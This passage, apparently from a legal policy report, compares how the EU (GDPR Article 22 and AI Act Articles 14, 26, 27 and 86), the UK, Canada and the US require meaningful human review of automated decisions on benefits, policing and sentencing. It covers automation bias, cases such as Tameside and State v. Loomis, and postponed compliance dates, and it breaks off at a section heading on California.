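Ireland took over the talks in July. The member states' ambassadors examined an Irish compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, summarises the 179-page mandate (ST 14756/26), describing its provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents. The summary does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the mandate kept the June wording.

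The European Parliament has not adopted a position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, so the existing Article 22 remains in force. The Commission's version would keep the word "solely", so the question the Court faced in SCHUFA would remain.

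### Britain's new starting point

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally let an organisation take a solely automated decision if it provides safeguards, whereas the EU's Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless an exception applies.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
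|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Meaning of "solely" | Left to courts and regulators | No meaningful human involvement |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, with safeguards | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest plus a contractual or legal basis |
| Power to adjust the test | EU legislators | Parliament, or ministers with its approval |

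Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Parliament has written into law the regulators' view that a token gesture is not enough, but it has not specified how much reading, time or independence makes a review meaningful.

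Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as the medical information on which disability benefits depend. The law is more permissive for other benefits. Since 1998, British legislation has allowed a computer to take social security decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. The DWP can rely on that power when its advances model leads to an automatic approval.

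*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the safeguards in Article 22C have been in force since 5 February 2026 and cover significant, solely automated decisions that use personal data. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of these specific rights applies once a person has been meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the AI had a large influence on the outcome.

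Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations that define certain kinds of review as meaningful or not meaningful. They could stop agencies from relying on reviews that last a few seconds, or they could declare a fairly weak review sufficient, which would remove the safeguards for everyone whose case was reviewed that way. The government has an interest in how the regulations define meaningful review, because its own departments are among the largest users of algorithmic decision systems.

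British police are subject to similar rules, but they may postpone the safeguards in some cases, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. If they do, they must have a person reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the new articles, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the other information available, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. This is close to the EU regulators' test and to the ordinary meaning of the new British definition. British courts may also consider SCHUFA, but the judgment does not bind them because the Court of Justice delivered it after Brexit. A British judge could decide that a caseworker who reads the files is meaningfully involved even if she follows 97 percent of scores, without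 considering whether the score itself was the decision.

### Must officials know how reliable the advice is?

Public law can apply even when a person takes part in the decision. Huq, writing for the UK Constitutional Law Association, argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation may have a duty to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. Huq bases this argument on a 1970s dispute about schools.

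The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. A newly elected council chose to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council could not select them in time, decided that it was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

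The order was unlawful. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

A risk score can put a caseworker in a similar position. She knows that the software has rated a claim 8 out of 10, but not whether most claims with that score are fraudulent or only 1 in 20. She may also not know whether the software works equally well for young and old claimants, or whether anyone has tested it since the benefit rules changed. Huq argues that a reasonable inquiry should cover the system as well as the facts of the case. The authority should know more about the system the more an official relies on it and the more serious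 the decision is.

The legal standard is low. In later cases, the courts have mostly let the authority choose what to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, so a claimant cannot win by showing that another test would have been useful. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that judges can keep the existing standard, because information about reliability becomes central to a rational decision when an official depends heavily on a recommendation.

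Huq's approach requires less of the courts, so they are more likely to accept it, but it may also protect claimants less. An agency with one favourable evaluation could probably satisfy the standard, even if independent researchers would find the evaluation weak. The DWP's assessment of its advances model, in which a refusal counts as proof that a flag was correct, might be enough for a court unwilling to examine the statistics.

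It may also matter who has the information. The people who test a system are seldom those who use it, and English courts have held that a minister does not automatically know everything civil servants know. By the same logic, a technical report might not help a caseworker who never saw it or a summary of it. Agencies could address this fairly cheaply by telling staff how often each score is right, and for whom. The DWP's caseworkers, however, do not see the score and so cannot rely on it. Any duty to investigate the model would therefore have to fall mainly on the officials who chose it to select claims.

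The Court of Appeal reached a related result in 2020, but under equality law rather than the Tameside duty. Ed Bridges had challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The police had never tried to verify that the software was free of racial or sex bias, and its manufacturer withheld details of the training data for commercial reasons. The police pointed out that officers checked each match before acting on it, but the judges did not consider this enough because people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces.

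That case is the strongest support for Huq's view that a human check does not excuse an authority from learning about its software. But the equality duty is more demanding than Tameside and covers only discrimination, not general inaccuracy. A claimant who wins under Tameside may still not get the benefit, because the court will usually quash the refusal and tell the agency to decide again, and the agency can refuse again once it has made proper inquiries.

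## What does the EU AI Act require of human overseers?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions in which no person took a real part. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system and sets out what the overseer needs for the job. It divides the work between the system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A benefits agency that buys a scoring tool is a deployer, and an agency that builds its own tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

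The Act has been in force since August 2024, but in 2026 legislators postponed its oversight duties. These duties will not apply to most public systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Which public uses are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Most government decisions about individuals fall under Annex III. CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines* names the annex's eight areas, which include employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

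A system must match a specific entry within one of these areas. The entry on benefits covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other entries cover software that ranks job applicants, estimates someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, or helps a court apply the law to the facts. None of these entries mentions child protection, so a European version of Allegheny County's screening score might not match any of them unless a regulator regarded an investigation as an essential service to the family.

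It is also hard to tell whether the Act's oversight requirements cover fraud models. These models select claims for a check that establishes whether the claimant is eligible, and the Dutch childcare scandal is a good reason to cover them. An agency could still argue that a model like this only sets the order of work, because it does not refuse anybody.

Even a listed system is not high-risk if it has no material influence on decisions, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents. The provider makes this judgment itself, but must record its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so most risk scores do not qualify.

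The Act applies only to AI, meaning systems that infer how to produce their output. Its recitals exclude software that merely carries out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a person's income evenly across fortnights, which needs no inference, so the Act's oversight duties would probably not have covered it.

### What the provider has to build

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 14*, incorporating the 2026 amendments). The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Riskier and more autonomous systems need stronger measures.

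Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Item (a) is to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions. A caseworker would need to know roughly how often a high score is wrong, and for which claimants. Supplying this information does not guarantee that anyone absorbs it, as the unread training material in Douglas County showed.

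Item (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations to a person who decides. The Act names no other cognitive bias, such as algorithm aversion or selective adherence, although professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lost money mainly by ignoring good advice. Officials who have learned only to distrust the system may become worse at using it.

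Item (c) is to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. This can be difficult even with such tools. The Douglas County screen displayed the probability behind each score, and the teams still argued about whether a 12 was high.

Under item (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The item sets no standard for how easy this must be. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool requires officials to explain why they reject its output but not why they accept it. A provider in the EU could argue that a similar design satisfies item (d), since officials remain free to reject the output. A regulator could answer that the design makes oversight less effective and so conflicts with the article's first paragraph.

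Item (e) is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. A robot is usually safe standing still, but the safe state for a benefits system is much less obvious, because claimants may miss rent payments if every claim waits while engineers look for a fault. The provider and the office would have to agree in advance whether staff then handle claims or the office makes provisional payments.

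All five items describe what the overseer can do, and none describes the results of oversight. A reviewer who understands the score, knows about automation bias and is free to override the system can still introduce more errors than she fixes.

### What the deployer has to arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. These requirements address several of the failures in Poland's employment offices, where advisers had formal authority but little training, and some managers discouraged overrides. An office that ran its system this way would struggle to show that its advisers had either authority or support.

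The next paragraph weakens this requirement by preserving the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file. A claimant's lawyer could argue that a caseworker with two minutes for each claim lacks necessary support, while the agency could reply that the article leaves staffing decisions to it.

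Other duties concern the system as a whole. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. A public authority may not use a system missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

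Deployers must keep the logs the system generates for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. This may be enough to investigate a refused advance, but under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people had to answer questions about income from up to five years earlier. An agency that reclaims benefits it paid years earlier would be wise to keep its logs for much longer, if data protection law allows.

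The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed a related duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers of any AI system formerly had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 did not change, so people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

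### Two people for a face match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule that two reviewers must agree works by raising the threshold for action. Suppose a system proposes 100 matches, of which 60 are wrong. A single reviewer who confirms half of the wrong matches and 90 percent of the right ones will confirm matches for 30 innocent people and 36 wanted ones. Two such reviewers, judging independently, will both confirm the matches for only 15 innocent people, but also for about four fewer wanted ones.

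The benefit of having two reviewers depends on their independence. Two people who look at the same blurred image tend to make the same mistakes, and the second may defer to the first if she knows the first's answer. Under the Act's recitals, automatically logging the two verifications could be enough, but a log cannot show whether the second reviewer examined the image properly.

EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the rule if they consider it disproportionate. These fields include the most obvious public users of the technology, and a false match in them can lead to arrest or detention. A government that wants to spare its police the second check can therefore legislate to remove it.

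The Act also bans most police use of live identification in public places. When police search recordings for a suspect, they generally need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. One reviewer could satisfy that last condition, but officers in London's trials stopped 14 wrong people after looking at the matches.

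### What the office must assess and explain

Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses a listed high-risk system. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* sets out. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

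The assessment describes how and how often the office will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer and what the office will do if the harm occurs. It must also describe how the office will carry out human oversight. The office then reports the results to the national regulator, known as a market surveillance authority.

The assessment makes an office think about oversight before it starts, when changing a contract or hiring staff is still fairly easy. But an office can describe its oversight accurately without knowing whether it works. The 2026 amendments reduce duplicate work by letting the office reuse parts of the assessment it has already made under data protection law. They also instruct the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, though an office could fill one in with standard answers without considering whether they apply.

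Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision affecting them based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

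Unlike the GDPR's guarantee of an explanation, this right does not disappear when a person takes the decision. A caseworker who refuses a claim after weighing a score would have to be able to say that there was a score and how it mattered. The DWP's practice of hiding the score raises a harder question, because a caseworker who never sees it arguably does not base the refusal on it. The claimant would then learn nothing about why the office picked her claim. (The Act does not apply to the DWP, but an agency in the EU could copy the design.)

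### A benefits office that wants to comply

A city might buy software that rates housing benefit claims from 1 to 10 and recommends refusal at 8 or above. The table gives examples of what the provider and the city might reasonably do about each of the five items. The Act does not prescribe any of these steps in such detail.

| Item in Article 14(4) | The provider | The city | Not defined |
|---|---|---|---|
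| (a) Understand limits | States how often a score of 8 or more is wrong, and for whom | Trains caseworkers with those figures and real files | How much training is enough |
| (b) Automation bias | Has caseworkers record their own view before they see the score, and tests whether this helps | Allows time to read the file | Whether a warning alone would do |
| (c) Interpret output | Shows which facts raised the score | Lets caseworkers check those facts with the claimant | How detailed the reasons must be |
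| (d) Override | Makes rejecting a recommendation as quick as accepting it | Instructs managers not to penalise well-founded overrides | Whether extra paperwork is acceptable |
| (e) Stop | Supplies a procedure for switching off the scores | Decides who may use it and keeps staff able to work without scores | Whether a caseworker or only a manager can stop it |

The city would also register its use, complete the assessment, tell claimants about the software and prepare explanations. Suppose it does all this, but the software gives a woman a score of 9 because it cannot confirm her address, and a caseworker wrongly refuses her claim. If the caseworker read the file, understood the score and had the authority to pay, everyone may still have complied with the Act. The woman would have to challenge the refusal under ordinary benefits law.

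Suppose caseworkers accept every recommendation for a year. This should worry the city, which has a duty to monitor the system, but the Act sets no override rate or error rate at which the city must act. The provider may not hear about the problem unless the city reports it.

### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later. Legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national regulators were not in place on time.

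| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Latest date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Act covers a listed system that is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if someone later changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which legislators did not move. A claimant could therefore be scored by an old tool for more than two and a half years after new ones have to comply.

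The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If a vendor first sells a tool in 2027, a city could buy the same version in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. An agency that knows its software encourages rubber-stamping also has a reason to delay redesigning it, because a significant change would make the duties apply sooner.

The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so an agency would have a strong argument that nobody can use the right before December 2027. The duty to tell people about the system does not apply until then either, so few claimants would know to ask for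 an explanation.

### Standards and guidelines still to come

Technical standards are supposed to settle much of what the Act leaves open. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025.

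The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, came out in October 2026 and covers providers' quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard on human oversight is still a draft, which the German standards body DIN published for comment in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for that bias, overloaded overseers, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other.

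These are the right subjects, and the clause on testing could matter a great deal if it stays in the final version. But the standard is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, so it may do little about a city's caseloads. Reading the draft also costs at least €105.20, which is strange when the debate is about public decisions. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

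The Commission is also late with its guidelines. It had until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, but published only a draft, in May. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification and leaves compliance to later documents. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

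One useful amendment requires the Commission's future guidelines on the high-risk requirements to cover Article 26 as well. The guidelines could therefore explain what competence, authority and support mean in an office. They would not bind the courts, but regulators would probably follow them.

### Can a provider design awareness?

Legal scholars have paid particular attention to item (b), which brings a concept from psychology, automation bias, into legislation. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The software company has to enable a caseworker to be aware of the bias, but it cannot reduce her workload or change how her manager reacts to an override.

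The duty is also difficult to enforce. A regulator can check whether a screen shows a warning, but not whether a tired caseworker had it in mind. A wrong approval does not prove that she was biased either, since relying on software that is usually right can be reasonable.

Awareness may not change behaviour. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people warned about a discriminatory AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one. This is weak evidence against warnings, though, because neither group followed the AI much.

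Defenders of the provision can reply that it regulates the software and its instructions, not anyone's state of mind, since it requires the provider to *enable* people to remain aware. A company can meet this requirement with better measures than a warning, such as having the software ask for the caseworker's view before showing its own output, or inserting test cases with known answers. Article 26 deals with the workplace.

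This reply is more convincing for the software than for overseers' working conditions. The required training and support could be read to include a reasonable caseload, but the deployer's freedom to organise its resources suggests otherwise. *Automation bias in the AI Act* proposes that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people use AI. That would let the requirement improve as the evidence does, though it would still affect agencies mainly through the products they buy.

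### Must anyone show that oversight works?

Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee. This could plausibly mean that the overseer has the means to intervene, or that her interventions reduce harm.

The list in paragraph 4 supports the first reading because it contains only abilities. The arrangements for checking compliance also support it. Providers must declare how accurate their system is, but that figure covers only the software, not the results when a caseworker uses it. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an assessment by an outside body, so the provider of a benefits-scoring system assesses its own compliance. Each member state also decides how far its regulators can fine public authorities.

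The second reading has some support too. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems to find suitable measures for managing them. If oversight is one of those measures, a provider should arguably test it with people, because testing only the software would not show whether anyone can oversee it effectively.

Walter proposed comparing results with and without human review, which would have removed the doubt, but legislators did not require it. A full trial in every office would be difficult. A vendor might be unable to run that many, and a small town might have too few cases or never learn what would have happened to the people it refused. Most of these difficulties could be avoided if the vendor tested the system once with experienced caseworkers, using files with known answers, and each town occasionally planted a few such files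 to see whether its own staff did as well.

Without a stricter standard or a court ruling, an office that kept good training records and never measured its reviewers' errors would probably comply.

### Does Article 14 cover unfair outputs?

Fundamental rights include the right not to suffer discrimination, so the aims of Article 14 extend to discriminatory outputs. Langer and colleagues' definition of an error, which includes unfairness, fits this reading.

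The article's details fit unfairness less well. Item (a) refers to "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but a model that reproduces the bias in its training data may be working exactly as its designers expected. An individual overseer may also see too few cases to notice the bias. Suppose a model flags 20 percent of foreign claimants and 10 percent of citizens, and a caseworker handles ten foreign claimants and 20 citizens in a week. She will see about two flags from each group and could easily conclude that the model treats them equally.

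One answer is that other parts of the Act address such patterns. Providers must examine their data for bias, and public bodies must consider affected groups in the assessment under Article 27. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers may also process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when necessary to detect and correct bias, but the amendments state that they are not obliged to. Equality bodies can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, but the documentation will not help them much if nobody has measured the disparity.

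A caseworker can notice that a score is unfair to one claimant, for example because it penalises a woman for moving to a refuge, while the office looks for patterns across thousands of claims. This division of work is reasonable but incomplete, because the Act gives the caseworker the power to override the score but does not oblige the office to compare its results by ethnic origin.

Some unfairness would remain even if everyone carried out oversight well, because it comes from the benefit rules rather than the AI. A Dutch official with every power in Article 14 would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

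## What do Canada, the United States and other countries require?

Canada requires a person to make the final decision only when a system scores above a certain level of risk. The United States has no general rule. Several other countries let people ask for a review after the decision. Some of these rules are statutes that a refused applicant can rely on in court, while others are a government's instructions to its own staff.

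### Canada's four levels

Federal departments in Canada have had to comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making since April 2020. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that controls departments' spending, issued the directive in 2019. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments to 24 June 2025.

The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people and, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems that only help an official who makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a human decision-maker. The directive also covers software that follows fixed rules, so a program that averaged people's income, as Robodebt did, would need an assessment in Canada.

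That assessment is an online questionnaire, which a department must complete and publish before it starts using a system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Answers about risk can total up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines the system's level.

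| Level | Expected impact | Share of maximum score | Must a person take the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | No |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | No |
| III | High | 51–75% | Yes |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Yes |

The directive has always specified who decides more clearly than how they should decide. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of the 2025 amendments, proposed that at Levels III and IV people review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. It also proposed that departments record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. These records don't establish which overrides were right, but an agency would need them to find out.

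A department that earns at least 80 percent of the 77 points for risk reduction has its system's risk score cut by 15 percent, which can lower the system's level without making it any safer. Suppose a benefits tool scores 95 points, or 56 percent, which puts it at Level III. With 62 points for risk reduction, its score falls to about 81, or 48 percent. That puts it at Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The same can happen to any system with a risk score between roughly 87 and 99. Departments earn the points for measures such as consultations, audit trails and documented tests for bias, which are worth having but do not replace an official who can hear a claimant's explanation.

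Under the other rule, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but it has the opposite effect for questions about harm, because a department that has not investigated a risk scores as if the risk were small.

### An employment insurance model at Level I

Canada pays employment insurance to people who have lost their jobs, and staff recalculate a claim when new information arrives, for instance from an employer. This creates about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine learning model for clearing the backlog of old claims. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department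 can then close the claims it expects to stay the same, and officers concentrate on the others.

The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, and the model scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of the points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information and combines several sources. Another seven came from answers that the effects would be small, brief and reversible. The last five were for the kind of decision, the partial automation and the consequences of not using the system. The department also answered that claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high, which added no points.

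No person has to take part in a Level I decision. The department still planned to have staff check a random sample of the claims that the model marked as unchanged, and to have an officer recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about the file. The random checks are probably the better safeguard, since claimants who do not know they are owed money have no reason to ask.

Employment and Social Development Canada says the model is 90 percent accurate at spotting unchanged claims. If this means that 900 of every 1,000 claims it marks as unchanged really are, the other 100 people would miss a correction. But it could also mean that the model recognises 900 of every 1,000 unchanged claims, and then the figure isn't enough to work out how many people would miss one. The department says the worst outcome would be closing the claim of someone who should have received more, yet it rated the likely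 effect on people's economic interests as little or none.

Level I is still defensible here. A small correction to an old claim matters less than the loss of someone's whole income, and without the model those corrections would have waited in the backlog too. The weakness is that the department that wanted the system also judged how much harm it could do.

### An internal rule

In *Directive*, an analysis of the amended text, Mabkhout (2026) points out that the text gives the people affected no specific remedy. A department that ignores its requirements may lose funding or face other consequences inside government. A refused claimant can ask a court to review the decision under ordinary administrative law, but cannot sue the department for putting its system at the wrong level.

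The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the main child benefit. It also exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department has changed them significantly. By 2026, departments had published only 32 assessments, while a government register listed more than 400 AI systems. Many of the listed systems are still in development or do not make decisions about people, so the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rules. But Mabkhout considers it a sign that the directive has had a fairly limited effect so far.

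Nor does the directive deal with automation bias, even at Levels III and IV, where a person must take the final decision.

### Due process in the United States

No American law gives people a general right to have a human decide their case. The nearest thing is the constitutional guarantee of due process before the government takes a person's life, liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare recipient must have a hearing before the agency stops her payments. She can answer the evidence against her, and an impartial decision-maker must give reasons. These requirements imply that a human must decide at the hearing, but not when the agency makes its first decision.

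Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require such a hearing before the government stopped a man's disability benefits. It set out three considerations that courts still use to decide how much procedure a person is due: the importance of what the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrongful loss and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the cost to the government.

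The second consideration is close to a test of whether human review works, but it counts only wrongful losses. If a reviewer corrects 40 wrongful terminations of benefits but mistakenly keeps 90 other people on benefits, total errors rise by 50 while wrongful losses fall by 40. The 90 mistaken payments matter only as a cost to the public. A court could therefore value a review that makes the agency's decisions less accurate overall. It could do so without figures, since judges usually estimate the value of a safeguard by argument.

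People have used due process claims to challenge bad algorithms. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho ruled that a formula for setting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities was too unreliable to be constitutional. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused could seek damages from the state for taking their money without due process.

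The protection is weaker for someone who has never received the benefit. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a new applicant has "property" to lose, although many lower courts have accepted that she does if the law entitles her to the payment. She will often depend on the programme's own rules. For food stamps, federal law requires a hearing for people who dispute a refusal. It also requires the state staff who certify households to be public employees hired on merit, which assumes that staff do the certifying.

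### A risk score at sentencing

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales, and the judge referred to the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

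Loomis argued that this violated due process. He could not check the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. The scores described how groups of similar people had behaved, but he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. The tool also took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he could not see how the software weighed them. The judge also had other information and was free to disagree with the scores. The court accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate.

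The court set conditions on how judges use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many members of minorities as high risk.

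These conditions are difficult to apply. The court let judges use a low score as a reason to divert someone from prison, but a judge who does that is using scores to help decide who goes to prison. The chief justice wrote separately that a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it. An appeals court can check whether the judge gave other reasons, but it cannot tell whether the score affected how much weight the judge gave them. After Virginia introduced scores, its judges, who also had full discretion, gave longer sentences to people with high scores.

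In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, though it remains the best-known American decision on advice from an algorithm.

### "High-impact" AI in federal agencies

US federal agencies have more detailed instructions in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights or access to important government services.

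An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact and monitor it. Its operators need training specific to the system, and the agency must ensure human oversight "suitable" for the use. The law firm Covington (2025) lists timely human review and a chance to appeal among the requirements, although the memorandum qualifies these with "when appropriate". The Biden memorandum had gone further, requiring agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative where practicable.

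M-25-21 also calls for periodic "assessment" of the people who operate the AI, which few other rules do. An agency could meet this requirement by testing staff on files with known answers, but a quiz after a training course might also be enough.

Under the memorandum, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so adding a caseworker does not exempt it. But the agency can argue that the output is not a principal basis for the decision because the caseworker also considers many other things. Judging that claim would require the same kind of evidence that a European court would need to decide whether a lender draws strongly on a credit score. The memorandum does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it would not cover software that only averages income.

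Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Small pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver, and the agency must generally publish a summary. A further memorandum in December 2025 set conditions for the language models that agencies buy, such as ideological neutrality, but was not about human review of decisions.

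The public cannot enforce M-25-21, which states that it creates no rights for them. It also does not govern the state agencies that handle unemployment insurance, food stamps and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The memorandum may therefore help someone claiming disability benefits from the federal Social Security Administration, but not someone applying for food stamps.

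### State laws and federal resistance

US states have mostly regulated their own agencies piecemeal. A 2025 Virginia law requires a judge or other responsible official to make decisions about matters such as bail, sentencing and parole, and forbids making them without human involvement. It also preserves people's right to object to an AI tool's recommendation. The law does not define "involvement", so a judge who followed every recommendation might still comply.

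Connecticut chose institutional oversight instead, and since 2023 has required an inventory of the state's AI systems and continuing assessments of whether they discriminate unlawfully. California also keeps an inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies, and a 2019 law requires its pretrial services to validate their risk tools at least every three years. Validation tests whether the scores predict behaviour, but not how judges use them.

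In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to identify burdensome laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, he called for Congress to override them. His proposal excluded states' own purchase and use of AI, and the White House's recommendations to Congress in March 2026 made a similar exception. A rule on how a state benefits office uses risk scores would therefore be fairly safe from being overridden, and safer than a law that also binds private companies.

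### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

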